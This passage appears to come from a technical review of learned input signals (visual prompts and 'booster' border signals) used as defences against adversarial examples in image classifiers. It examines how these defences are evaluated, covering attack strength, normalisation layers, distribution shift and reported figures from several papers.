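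An attack on the whole defence is easy to write down. The composed classifier gives class i the score fᵢ(x + bᵢ), so the attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximises

largest fₖ(x + δ + bₖ) over k ≠ y − f_y(x + δ + b_y).

Gradients can flow through all of this expression. Each step takes ten forward passes, then computes gradients for only two copies, those for the true class and its strongest rival.

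Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, retested C-AVP on an ordinary ResNet-18 while comparing it with their own defence. Their results depend heavily on how the classifier chooses the prompt and on what the attacker knows. All three tests below use CIFAR-10.

| How the classifier chooses the prompt | Attack | Clean | Robust |
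|---|---|---|---|
| By the network's label for the unprompted image | AutoAttack at 8/255 | 92.67% | 0.61% |
| By the rule of Chen and colleagues | AutoAttack at 8/255 | 52.17% | 32.26% |
| Unclear | Gradient attack through the true class's prompt | 77.74% | 0.01% |

Xu and colleagues introduce the attack in the last row as the case where the prompts leak to the attacker, which implies that AutoAttack ran without them. The retest therefore came close to the original result (32.26% compared with 34.75%) only when the attacker did not use the prompts. When the attacker did use them, robust accuracy fell almost to zero.

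This is strong but not decisive evidence against C-AVP. Xu and colleagues had an interest in making a competing method look weak. They also retrained the prompts for the last test, and the resulting classifier's clean accuracy matches neither of the other two. Their attack passes through only one prompt, while a complete attack would use all ten. We don't know how robust the original prompts are to a complete attack, but there is little reason to expect much robustness.

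The same experiments also show that a signal-unaware test is weak. Xu and colleagues blurred the attacked images before classifying them with the ordinary, undefended ResNet-18. Accuracy rose from zero to 25.92% under AutoAttack, and it rose to 56.79% under an L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. C-AVP with its own selection rule reached 32.26% and 46.78% on these two attacks, and its clean accuracy was 52.17%, compared with 70.57% for the network with blurring. Because the Carlini-Wagner attack keeps its perturbation small, almost any later change to the image can push the example back across the decision boundary. A learned signal can therefore raise accuracy in this test without making the classifier more stable.

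Xu and colleagues' defence adds a fixed signal for each class. They split an image into waves with a Fourier transform and add one learned pattern to the phases, which hold much of the shape, and another to the amplitudes, which hold much of the texture. For the ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their weighting scheme reduced the amplitude pattern's weight to zero, so only the phase pattern remained. The defence kept 37.34% accuracy under AutoAttack when the attack did not take the signal into account. After retraining against an attacker who knows the signal, it kept 27.95% when that attacker took 20 steps and 17.64% when they took 40. Doubling the steps lowered accuracy by about ten points, so the attack had clearly not converged at 20 steps, and running it beyond 40 might well lower accuracy further.

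Xu and colleagues also repeated the tests on a ResNet-18 that had already been adversarially trained. Without any prompt, its accuracy was 84.22% on clean images and 44.94% under AutoAttack. C-AVP raised these to 84.28% and 45.79%. So even in a test that favours the signal, the prompts added less than one point, and the rest of the accuracy came from the network's weights. The phase and amplitude prompts raised AutoAttack accuracy to 52.31%, but the retrained version had 47.04% accuracy against 40 steps of the prompt-aware attack. That attack is probably weaker than AutoAttack, so the gain over the network without prompts is smaller than it first appears and could be close to zero.

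### Robustness inherited from the weights

If an adversarially trained network contributes nearly all the robustness, a defender might skip the adversarial term and learn the signal on clean images only. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting*. They froze ImageNet networks and learned prompts that adapt them to other data sets, such as photographs of flowers or traffic signs. As in the square-counting experiment of Elsayed and colleagues, certain ImageNet labels stand for the new classes. The labels are matched to the classes either at random or by a mapping that is revised during training according to the network's predictions.

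Prompts had no robustness on ordinary networks but some on adversarially trained ones, even though the adversarial training involved neither the prompts nor the new data sets. Li and colleagues call this inheritance. They also noticed that prompts for ordinary networks look like noise, while prompts for robust ones contain recognisable shapes and textures. This agrees with earlier findings that the input gradients of robust networks follow visible features of the image, but it does not explain why the robustness carries over.

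Prompts were much less accurate on the robust network than on the ordinary one. With a ResNet-50 and revised label matching, a prompt classified 53.94% of traffic signs correctly on the ordinary network and 17.64% on the robust one. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, the figures were 38.87% and 11.51%.

Their robustness figures need care for two reasons. The only attack tested is FGSM, which takes a single step, and the reported adversarial accuracy counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack. With random label matching on CIFAR-100, one robust network has an adversarial accuracy of 77.77% but a clean accuracy of 3.79%. Its robust accuracy by the usual definition, the share of all images classified correctly under attack, is therefore about 3%.

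To recover some clean accuracy, Li and colleagues propose Prompt Boundary Loose, which works on the output instead of the image. It divides the network's thousand ImageNet scores into groups of T, represents each group by its highest score, and matches each new class to a group instead of a single label. Their formula defines T as the number of groups, but their settings only make sense if T is the group size, because they use T = 3 for a data set of 102 flower species, which needs at least 102 groups. Grouping helps because images of one new class often activate several ImageNet labels, and any label in the group now counts.

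*Exploring Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the study, renames the method Prompt Boundary Loosening and adds a vision transformer. Grouping raised clean accuracy in nearly all of the paper's 64 comparisons on robust networks, for example from 58.12% to 63.10% on satellite images with a ResNet-50. Its effect on these networks' adversarial accuracy was mixed. On house numbers, with the same network and random matching, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell from 67.50% to 59.08%, but clean accuracy rose enough that overall robust accuracy was about 20% with or without grouping.

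They also tested whether adversarially training the prompt helps when the network is already robust. The table shows the product of their two accuracies, which is the share of all test images that the ResNet-50 classifies correctly under FGSM.

| Data set | Prompt learned on clean images | Prompt learned adversarially | Clean, with grouping | Adversarial, with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 6.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
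| Textures | 7.9% | 9.1% | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| Pets | 10.5% | 9.2% | 12.9% | 12.0% |

Adversarial training of the prompt gained at most 2.5 points, did worse in three of the six comparisons, and took about six times as long. Regrouping the outputs, which uses no attacked images, did about as well. In this setting, most of the attainable improvement came from classifying more images correctly before any attack, as it did with the penalties in C-AVP.

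### When the frozen network is not robust

In *TARP-VP*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly adapted ImageNet networks that they do not describe as adversarially trained. They put a learned frame around each CIFAR-10 picture and added a trainable output layer that converts ImageNet scores into scores for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The middle two columns below show robust accuracy at 8/255 for signals and output layers trained on clean images. For the first, the attacker computes the perturbation on the composed classifier, and for the second, on a separate ResNet-18. The last column shows white-box robust accuracy after adversarial training of the signal and output layer.

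| Frozen network | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD | White-box PGD after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.33% | 35.61% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 57.09% | 35.99% | 0% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 40.29% | 39.76% | 0% |
| ViT | 19.28% | 51.95% | 0% |
| Swin | 0% | 57.80% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | 43.22% | 89.11% | 0% |

The white-box figures follow no clear pattern, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that they mostly reflect the robustness the frozen networks already had. Gradient masking is at least as likely an explanation. The ResNet-152 did better against the white-box attack than against transferred examples, even though an attacker with full access can use those too. The paper reports the highest value reached during training, so the two figures may come from different stages. Unless that explains the difference, the white-box attack missed some adversarial examples. The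 paper gives no AutoAttack result, which could have shown whether gradient masking was the cause.

The failure of adversarial training is just as odd, because robust accuracy fell to zero. A classifier that ignores the image and always predicts the same class would score 10% under any attack, and the trainable output layer could have learned to do this. The zero therefore means that the training went wrong, not merely that the signal lacked capacity. Clean accuracy also collapsed, falling from 92.00% to 34.65% for the Swin transformer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suspect the mismatch between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on which the frozen network was trained. The universal prompt in the 2022 work, which used a frozen network trained on CIFAR-10, at least kept robust accuracy above 10%.

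They then trained the signals on adversarial examples computed in advance on the separate, fixed ResNet-18. Accuracy on transferred examples rose from 35.61% to 63.01% with the frozen ResNet-50, and from 57.80% to 79.14% with Swin. These figures apply only to transfer attackers. That restriction matters because Swin with a signal trained on clean images had 57.80% accuracy on transferred examples but zero against an attacker who had the classifier's gradients.

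### Visual prompts for CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that place matching pictures and captions close together. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. A defender can therefore add a learned signal to either the pixels or the text.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, compared the two on 11 data sets. All methods used the same frozen CLIP model, whose image network had already been adversarially trained. The visual prompt was Chen and colleagues' (2022) universal kind, because the class-wise kind generalised poorly to CLIP and these data sets. The table gives average accuracies after training on all the training data, except for ImageNet, where training used 100 images per class. The attack was 100-step PGD.

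| What the defender learns | Clean, 1/255 | Robust, 1/255 | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (hand-written text) | 45.2% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 10.3% |
| Visual prompt | 50.6% | 39.0% | 34.4% | 13.1% |
| New output layer | 71.1% | 56.9% | 54.9% | 27.5% |
| Text vectors shared by all classes | 70.9% | 54.3% | 54.9% | 24.8% |
| Text vectors for each class | 73.5% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 27.0% |

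At 4/255, the visual prompt added 2.8 points to the 10.3% that the weights already provided. With only 16 training images per class, it added one point. The text vectors and the new output layer added between 14 and 17 points, likely because CLIP's text vectors play the same role as a final layer's weights, so changing them changes how the classifier uses the image features. A pixel prompt has to change the features themselves through a frozen network that resists changes to its input.

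Using a visual prompt with the shared text vectors raised robust accuracy from 24.8% to 25.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 54.9% to 54.2%. Li, Guan and colleagues call the two methods complementary, which is true for robust accuracy, though the gain is only half a point.

They also tested how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the learned prompt. With the shared text vectors as the defense, robust accuracy was 24.8% when the attacker used those same vectors and more than 35% when the attacker used any of six other texts, four of them hand-written and two made of random letters or digits. For the visual prompt, they started from the code that Chen and colleagues released in 2022. According to their description, the training perturbations are computed without the prompt. This differs from the objective Chen and colleagues printed and adds to the doubt about whether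 the original experiments attacked the classifier with the prompt added.

*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports similar gaps, with C-AVP as a baseline on 11 data sets and 16 training images per class. C-AVP averaged 31.68% clean accuracy and 14.43% against 100 steps of PGD, while the paper's own method reached 71.76% and 41.81%. On classes absent from training, C-AVP scored 30.39% and 13.36%. A class-wise prompt cannot exist for an unseen class, so this baseline is presumably some shared version of the method.

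Li, Guan and colleagues obtained all their gains by starting from an image network with adversarially trained weights. With CLIP's ordinary weights, neither the visual prompt, the text vectors nor the new output layer could raise robustness effectively. The researchers consider this unsurprising, because these methods train far fewer values than the frozen networks contain.

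## How the signal shifts the input distribution

Adding a signal to the inputs creates a distribution shift, meaning that the classifier receives inputs that differ from those in its training set. The signal can therefore lower accuracy on ordinary images even if it helps against attacks. Correcting for the shift usually requires more training, which makes it harder to tell how much of any gain in robustness comes from the signal.

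### Canvas size and brightness

On the 42 × 42 canvas of Lee and colleagues, the border fills 740 of 1,764 pixels, or 42%. Suppose the picture has a mean pixel value of 0.47, about the CIFAR-10 average, and the border is white, with value 1. The mean of the whole canvas is then

(1,024 × 0.47 + 740 × 1) / 1,764 ≈ 0.69.

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift an image's mean pixel value by at most about 0.03, while the border shifts it about seven times as far.

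A convolutional network can process a picture enlarged by a border if it averages its features over all positions at the end. Such a network usually pads the picture with zeros, and training has tuned its filters to that edge. The border replaces the zeros around the picture with a strong pattern. Other networks accept only one input size, so the defender must either shrink the picture to make room for the border or cover part of the picture with it.

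### Normalisation layers

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature channel:

output = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel over the current batch, and γ and β are learned. The layer also keeps running averages of μ and σ and uses these averages at test time.

A channel that copies brightness might have a stored mean of 0.47, a stored standard deviation of 0.25, γ = 1 and β = 0. With the white border, the true mean is 0.69 and the true standard deviation is about 0.32.

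| Output of the layer | Plain picture | Border, stored statistics | Border, recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average picture pixel | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Border pixel | – | 2.12 | 0.95 |
| Mean over the canvas | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of picture pixels | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

With stored statistics, the normalisation layer applies a fixed function to each value, so the picture's pixels come out the same as they would without the border. The border's values come out more than two standard deviations above the usual mean and cause damage in later layers, where filters and pooling mix them with the picture. Recomputing the statistics brings the overall mean back to zero, but makes the picture darker and lowers its contrast. Group normalisation has this effect at test time too, because it computes its statistics for each image.

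If the overlay brightens every pixel equally, recomputing the statistics removes the shift except for the effects of clipping. It may also remove part of the defence, because the recomputed mean subtracts the average of the bias that the overlay adds in the first layer. Recomputing the statistics after learning the signal changes the composed classifier, so the defender needs to test it again.

### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

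The most detailed measurements of how a distribution shift affects normalisation come from networks trained on both clean and attacked images. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet and tested them against 2,000 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255, aimed at a random wrong class. Training on attacked images alone gave 39.2% robust accuracy. Adding clean images lowered this to 20.9%, but using separate batch normalisation layers for the two kinds of image raised it to 38.3%. Xie and Yuille concluded that clean and attacked images come from two different distributions, which a single set of normalisation statistics describes badly.

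Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used the same idea to raise accuracy on clean images. Their method, AdvProp, sends clean images through the main normalisation layers and attacked images through auxiliary ones, and shares all other weights. It drops the auxiliary layers at test time. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76.7% on ImageNet. Training on both kinds of image with shared normalisation layers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4.

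They then measured the mismatch by classifying clean images with the auxiliary layers. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the small EfficientNet-B0 and 1.9 points for the much larger EfficientNet-B7. But this swap replaces the learned γ and β along with the statistics, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the input distribution.

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated the two on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. For networks with separate parts for clean and attacked images, the table gives results for the attacked-image part.

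| Clean and attacked images share | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics, γ and β | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| γ and β only | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |
| Statistics only | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| Neither | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |

At this budget, separating either part recovers most of the robustness. At 16/255, separate statistics gave only 10.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, while separate γ and β gave 23.43%, about the same as separating everything. The fully shared network's accuracy drops sharply from PGD to AutoAttack, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

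Using the wrong statistics can still greatly reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues put the clean-image statistics into the attacked-image layers, accuracy under PGD fell from 51.33% to 17.1%. When they recomputed the statistics on clean images using the γ and β of the attacked-image layers, accuracy rose to 51.75%. So almost all of the drop came from collecting the statistics under different γ and β, rather than from collecting them on clean images.

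This undermines the evidence for two distributions. Xie and Yuille plotted statistics for clean and attacked images that lay far apart, but each set came from layers with their own γ and β. With the same γ and β, the two sets nearly coincide. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) shows a similar gap, but it compares two separately trained networks, whose γ and β also differ. Zhang and colleagues also found that random noise of size 16/255 shifted an ordinary network's statistics about as far as an attack did, although accuracy was 86.6% under the noise and zero under the attack. The size of the shift is evidently a poor guide to how vulnerable a classifier is.

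An injected signal avoids one practical difficulty of using separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) objects that AdvProp can perform best on both kinds of image only if the defender knows at test time which kind each one is. A defender who adds the signal to every image always knows that it is there, and can keep one set of normalisation layers for inputs with the signal.

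### Pooling and attention

Most convolutional classifiers average each feature over all positions before the final layer. As a simplification, suppose that 58% of the positions depend only on the picture and 42% only on the border. Let m be the correct class's lead over its strongest rival when the average covers the picture alone, and s the same lead for the border alone. With the border in place, the lead becomes

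0.58m + 0.42s.

If m = 2 and s = −3, this is −0.10, and the classifier mislabels a clean picture that it used to label correctly. In a real network, features near the edge depend on both the picture and the border, so the division between the two is less sharp.

The averaging also multiplies the gradient of the lead by 0.58. A blank border with s = 0 would therefore cut that gradient by 42% without making the classifier any more robust, because the lead shrinks by the same factor and the attacker still needs the same perturbation. So a smaller input gradient does not by itself show that a border signal protects a classifier. A fair test would compare the border signal with a blank border of the same width.

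In a vision transformer, extra tokens draw attention away from the image tokens. Suppose a picture has 196 image tokens, plus a class token that collects information for the final decision. If ten prompt tokens have the same attention scores as the rest, they get 10/207, or about 5%, of the attention. If their scores are higher by 3, each gets about 20 times as much attention as any other token, and together they get about half. The later layers were trained on plain images, so they are not prepared for either case. Stored statistics are less of a concern here, because these networks usually normalise each token separately, using only that token's own values.

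The effect of an added signal also depends on whether it carries position information. Transformers add a learned vector to each patch to mark where it lies in the picture. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unleashing the Power of Visual Prompting At the Pixel Level*, put a learned border around full-size pictures and classified them with a frozen CLIP model. Average accuracy on five data sets was 87.2% when the border patches had position vectors and 78.6% when they did not. For prompt tokens, adding the position vector of the first patch raised the average from 82.4% to 84.8%. Some of the accuracy lost when a defender adds a signal may therefore come from how the defender attaches it rather than from its content.

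### Prompt size and shrinking

A wider signal gives the defender more values to learn but hides or shrinks more of the picture. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, varied the size of the signal on satellite images with a frozen CLIP. Accuracy rose with size, then fell once the signal had more than about 70,000 values. The best design was a frame 30 pixels wide, which has 69,840 values and covers 46% of a 224 × 224 image. They suggest that a frame works well because the object is usually in the middle. But the best width is not very stable. *LaViP* (2023), another method for CLIP, found that average accuracy fluctuated with the width, and settled on 28 pixels.

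Wu and colleagues compared covering the edge of the picture with shrinking the picture to fit inside the frame. They kept the number of learned values constant and changed only the size of the picture.

| Picture size on a 224-pixel canvas | Average clean accuracy, 12 data sets |
|---|---|
| 224 (frame covers the edge) | 80.5% |
| 204 | 80.8% |
| 184 | 81.5% |
| 164 (no overlap) | 82.2% |

Shrinking the image to 164 × 164 pixels keeps only 54% of the pixels, yet it did better than covering the edge on ten of the twelve data sets. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 77.1% to 81.2%, probably because its images are originally 32 × 32 pixels and lose no detail at the smaller size. Shrinking did slightly worse on the other two data sets, scenes and pets, which consist of larger photographs.

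These studies adapt a network to new data, whereas a defender typically adds the signal to the kind of picture the classifier already handles well, so the signal has little room to improve clean accuracy and could reduce it. Bahng and colleagues found that prompts tended to help most on data least like ImageNet, their stand-in for CLIP's unpublished training data. A learned prompt raised accuracy on house numbers from 5.1% to 88.4%, but lowered it on food from 79.8% to 78.9% and on pets from 85.9% to 85.0%.

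### Three responses and their costs

The simplest response is to leave the classifier frozen and accept the loss of clean accuracy. This requires no retraining, and any change in accuracy is due to the signal. The loss can be small. On the frozen ResNet-18 of Chen and colleagues, a prompt learned on clean images lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point, while the universal prompt, learned on both clean and attacked images, lowered it by 67 points. Most of the larger loss therefore came from training the prompt to counter attacks, not from the mere presence of a pattern at the edge of the image.

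A defender can instead retrain the classifier on inputs that carry the signal, as Lee and colleagues do. The filters, γ and β, and the stored statistics then adapt to the new distribution. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and a 42 × 42 canvas adds to it because it has 1.7 times as many positions as the original. Retraining also fits the classifier to one signal, so a defender who later replaces the signal may have to train again.

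The third option keeps the weights frozen and adds a term to the signal's objective that preserves the features of clean images:

minimise over b: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(B(x + δ, b)), y) ] + λ · average of ‖h(B(x, b)) − h(x)‖².

Here h(x) stands for the features before the final layer, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Robustness Tokens, a defence for vision transformers, uses a term of this kind. The signal must change the network's response to attacked images but not to clean ones, which is difficult. In a linear network, the signal adds the same vector to the features of both, so the new term just pushes that vector towards zero. Even in a nonlinear network, a large λ limits how much the signal can help.

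Zhang and colleagues trained a network's weights with a related penalty on the difference between its outputs for clean and attacked images. At 16/255, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%. A penalty that compares inputs with and without a signal may behave differently.

### Crediting the signal after retraining

Retraining gives the classifier a larger canvas, more weight updates and new normalisation statistics, and a signal that changes during training also acts as data augmentation. Any of these could affect robustness.

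*You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an accuracy gain can be wrongly credited to the signal. The researchers used an overlay to adapt a frozen ImageNet ResNet-18 to 12 data sets. When they left the overlay at its starting values and fitted only a new mapping from the network's thousand outputs to the new classes, average clean accuracy was 69.1%. An earlier method that trained the overlay for 200 epochs but used a cruder mapping reached 50.7%. Training the overlay for 20 epochs on top of the new mapping added 2.8 points, nearly all of them from house numbers and traffic signs. Without the run with the untrained overlay, the whole rise from 50.7% to 71.9% could have been attributed to a better signal.

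For a defence that retrains the classifier, four comparisons separate the main causes:

- a classifier without a border that gets the same amount of training, which accounts for the extra updates;
- a classifier trained throughout with a blank border of the same width, which accounts for the larger canvas;
- a classifier trained with a random border that nobody optimises, which shows whether learning the signal matters;
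- the learned signal on weights that have not adapted to it, which shows what the signal does alone, including the harm from the shift.

Lee and colleagues ran a version of the equal-time comparison and tested their trained classifier with a blank border. The second test is a weaker control than training with a blank border from the start, because removing the signal after training shifts the input distribution in the opposite direction. A classifier that depends on its border will do worse without it, even if it is no more robust with the border than an ordinary classifier. Each comparison also needs its own white-box attack.

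## Training the classifier and a border signal together

Lee and colleagues train the classifier's weights and a border signal in turns instead of freezing the classifier, so the signal adapts to the classifier while the classifier adapts to the shift that the signal causes in its inputs. They call the resulting signal a booster signal.

### The four steps of an epoch

Training starts from random weights θ and a border b filled with Gaussian noise. Every epoch then makes four passes over the training images.

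1. Adversarial training with a blank border b₀. PGD attacks each batch of images X with the blank border around them, and the trainer updates the weights on the attacked batch X_adv: θ ← θ − τ_θ ∇_θ L_model(f(X_adv; θ), Y).
2. Fitting the signal on clean images. The weights stay fixed. For each group of m images, the trainer repeats this update K times: b ← b − τ_b ∇_b L(f(B(X, b)), Y).
3. Fitting the signal on attacked images. PGD attacks the group with the current signal in place, and the trainer then repeats this update K times: b ← b − τ_b ∇_b L(f(B(X_adv, b)), Y).
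4. Adversarial training with the signal in place. PGD attacks each batch with the new signal around it, and the trainer updates the weights with the same rule as in step 1.

Y stands for the correct labels, and τ_θ and τ_b are learning rates. L is the cross-entropy averaged over the group, and L_model is the loss of the defender's chosen adversarial training method. None of the printed rules clips b to the valid pixel range, which fits the argument that a signal outside the picture may be as strong as the defender likes.

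In the printed algorithm, PGD runs only once per group in step 3, before the K updates. The signal therefore trains against perturbations computed for a slightly older version of it. Ordinary adversarial training recomputes the attack before every update. If K is large, the signal may be trained to counter attacks that are no longer the worst ones.

With small groups of images, Lee and colleagues got about the same accuracy as with standard adversarial training, and larger groups raised both clean and robust accuracy. This makes sense because K updates on a few images pull the shared signal towards those images, and the next group then pulls it towards its own.

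Even with K = 1, an epoch of this procedure takes more than five times as much computation as an epoch of ordinary adversarial training. With seven PGD steps, ordinary adversarial training needs about eight gradient computations per image in each epoch, while this procedure's four steps together need 23 + 2K, or 25 when K = 1. Each computation also runs on a canvas with 1.7 times as many positions.

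### Accuracy with six training methods

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and WideResNet-28-10, a wide convolutional network with 28 layers. Lee and colleagues combined the signal with six training methods. The first is the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions. MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies, and GAIRAT to images whose predicted class an attack can change in a few steps. FAT and HAT are designed to lose less clean accuracy.

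| Training method | Clean, no booster | Clean, booster | AutoAttack, no booster | AutoAttack, booster network with blank border | AutoAttack, booster network with signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.59% | 86.69% | 47.93% | 47.00% | 52.32% |
| TRADES | 85.28% | 87.13% | 49.85% | 50.82% | 52.80% |
| MART | 85.71% | 87.29% | 51.01% | 51.46% | 53.95% |
| GAIRAT | 84.56% | 87.82% | 40.51% | 40.12% | 42.11% |
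| FAT | 87.48% | 87.92% | 46.72% | 46.57% | 47.75% |
| HAT | 86.85% | 87.95% | 52.52% | 52.09% | 54.55% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 1.0 points for FAT and by up to 4.4 points for standard adversarial training. Under 20 steps of PGD, it rises by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Clean accuracy also rises, by 0.4 to 3.3 points, which recovers some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

The signal helped in each of these comparisons, but the size of the gain varied. With standard adversarial training, it added 4.4 points on the WideResNet, 1.2 on a ResNet-18, and 0.4 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs. With GAIRAT, by contrast, the gain was larger on Tiny-ImageNet (3.9 points) than on CIFAR-10 (1.6).

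For ImageNet, Lee and colleagues put a 40-pixel border around 288 × 288 images. To save computation, they used a fast form of adversarial training at 4/255 on a ResNet-50. Clean accuracy rose from 55.45% to 56.68%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 23.84% to 25.50%.

The signal improved accuracy in all 19 comparisons under AutoAttack, with a median gain of 2.0 points. The tables give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, so some of the variation in the gains is presumably chance. With 10,000 test images, the difference between two networks with about 50% accuracy has a standard error of up to 0.7 points from sampling alone. Chance is unlikely to explain gains in all 19 comparisons, but they all used the same evaluation code, so a fault in the attack would affect every result.

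Lee and colleagues tested transfer attacks using AutoAttack examples computed on a separately trained WideResNet-34-10. With standard adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network classified 82.41% of these examples correctly without the booster and 83.91% with it. These results add little to the clean accuracies, since both figures are close to them and differ by about the same amount.

### Two figures for one result

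Lee and colleagues also compare the booster signal with five defences that process the picture before classification. JPEG compression and feature squeezing discard fine detail, and feature distillation is a modified form of JPEG compression. Total variation minimisation rebuilds a smoother version of the picture. The "reverse attack" computes a correcting perturbation for each picture. All five defences use a network with standard adversarial training.

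| Defence | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.59% | 54.21% | 49.19% | 47.93% | 22.8 ms |
| JPEG | 81.75% | 52.39% | 46.71% | 52.65% | 65.1 ms |
| Feature squeezing | 81.96% | 54.6% | 47.14% | 53.28% | 27.9 ms |
| Feature distillation | 72.25% | 54.3% | 48.9% | 48.62% | 39.6 ms |
| Total variation | 69.6% | 37.1% | 29.39% | 29.09% | 254.7 ms |
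| Reverse attack (four GPUs) | 78.95% | 56.39% | 50.01% | 53.67% | 604.2 ms |
| Booster signal | 86.69% | 57.50% | 51.28% | 54.32% | 25.3 ms |

The booster signal adds only 11% to the running time, but a graphics processor has unused capacity when it handles few pictures at once. With large batches, the extra time would probably be closer to 72%, which is how much the canvas grows.

The AutoAttack accuracy for the booster signal is 54.32% here but 52.32% in the main results, although the other three accuracies in the row are identical. The lower figure also appears in a control for training time, so 54.32% is probably a typing error. The paper contains at least one other typing error. It lists 84.51% accuracy under attack for a Tiny-ImageNet network with 52.72% clean accuracy, where 48.51% would fit the neighbouring values.

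The booster signal ranks first in the comparison under AutoAttack if its accuracy is 54.32%, but fourth if it is 52.32%, behind the reverse attack, feature squeezing and plain JPEG compression.

Even the headline accuracy of 52.32% under AutoAttack may be too high. AutoAttack combines four attacks, so it usually gives the lowest accuracy in a results table. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues report 18 pairs of accuracies under AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the AutoAttack figure is lower in 17 of them. The exception is the headline result, which is 51.28% under Carlini-Wagner. This can happen because their Carlini-Wagner attack limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation, while AutoAttack limits the largest change to a pixel. But in the other pairs, excluding those for GAIRAT, the AutoAttack figure is 0.3 to 2.1 points lower. A gap of that size would put the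 headline accuracy between 49.2% and 50.9%, and the gain over standard adversarial training at 1.3 to 3.0 points, in line with most of the other methods.

Some competing defences show the same reversal more strongly. JPEG compression lowers accuracy under PGD and Carlini-Wagner, yet appears to raise it under AutoAttack from 47.93% to 52.65%. Most likely, AutoAttack either ran on the network without the compression step or could not get useful gradients through it. If so, the comparison overstates JPEG's robustness. It is impossible to tell from the published figures whether the booster signal's own AutoAttack run had a similar fault.

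### Which pixels the attack may change

Lee and colleagues state that their attacks target images with the signal in place. If so, the test was not signal-unaware, but this does not establish whether the attack is also allowed to change the border.

Most of the evidence suggests that the attack perturbs the whole canvas, including the border. The formulas and the description of the blank-border test both add the perturbation after the border. In steps 1 and 4 of the algorithm, the attacked images go straight into the network, so they must already have a border. Only step 3 passes the attacked images through the injection operator again.

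If the network receives the perturbed border, the attack can change 5,292 values, compared with 3,072 in the picture alone. If the attack were perfect, the extra values could only make the defence look weaker than it is, but practical attacks are imperfect. Square Attack, for instance, would place many of its random squares partly or wholly on the border. If changes there have little effect, it wastes many of its 5,000 queries and may make the defence look too strong.

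A worse problem would arise if the attack perturbed the whole canvas and the injection operator then wrote the original signal back over the border, as step 3 might do. This would erase the attack's changes to the border before classification. PGD would have chosen the changes to the picture to work together with those to the border, so the changes to the picture might fail on their own. The reported accuracy would then be too high.

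Attacking the composed classifier f(B(x + δ, b)) and changing only δ avoids both problems.

### Extra training and a larger canvas

Each epoch with the booster signal contains two rounds of adversarial training, so the gain might come just from the extra training. Lee and colleagues checked this by training a standard network for as long as the booster version takes. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.21%, only 0.3 points above the ordinary run, so training time alone evidently does not explain the gain.

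More epochs of the same recipe are a poor use of extra computation, though, because adversarially trained networks tend to overfit when trained for long. A stronger baseline would use that computation for a larger network or more varied images. The control also covers only standard adversarial training, the method with the largest and least certain gain.

The test with a blank border checks whether the booster procedure just produces better weights and the signal does nothing. With a blank border, the booster networks score between 0.9 points lower and 1.0 points higher than the networks without a booster. Restoring the signal, with the weights unchanged, raises their scores by 1.2 to 5.3 points. This is the best evidence that the learned signal contributes something. The test is also fairer here than it would be for most retrained classifiers, because step 1 gives the network blank borders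 in every epoch.

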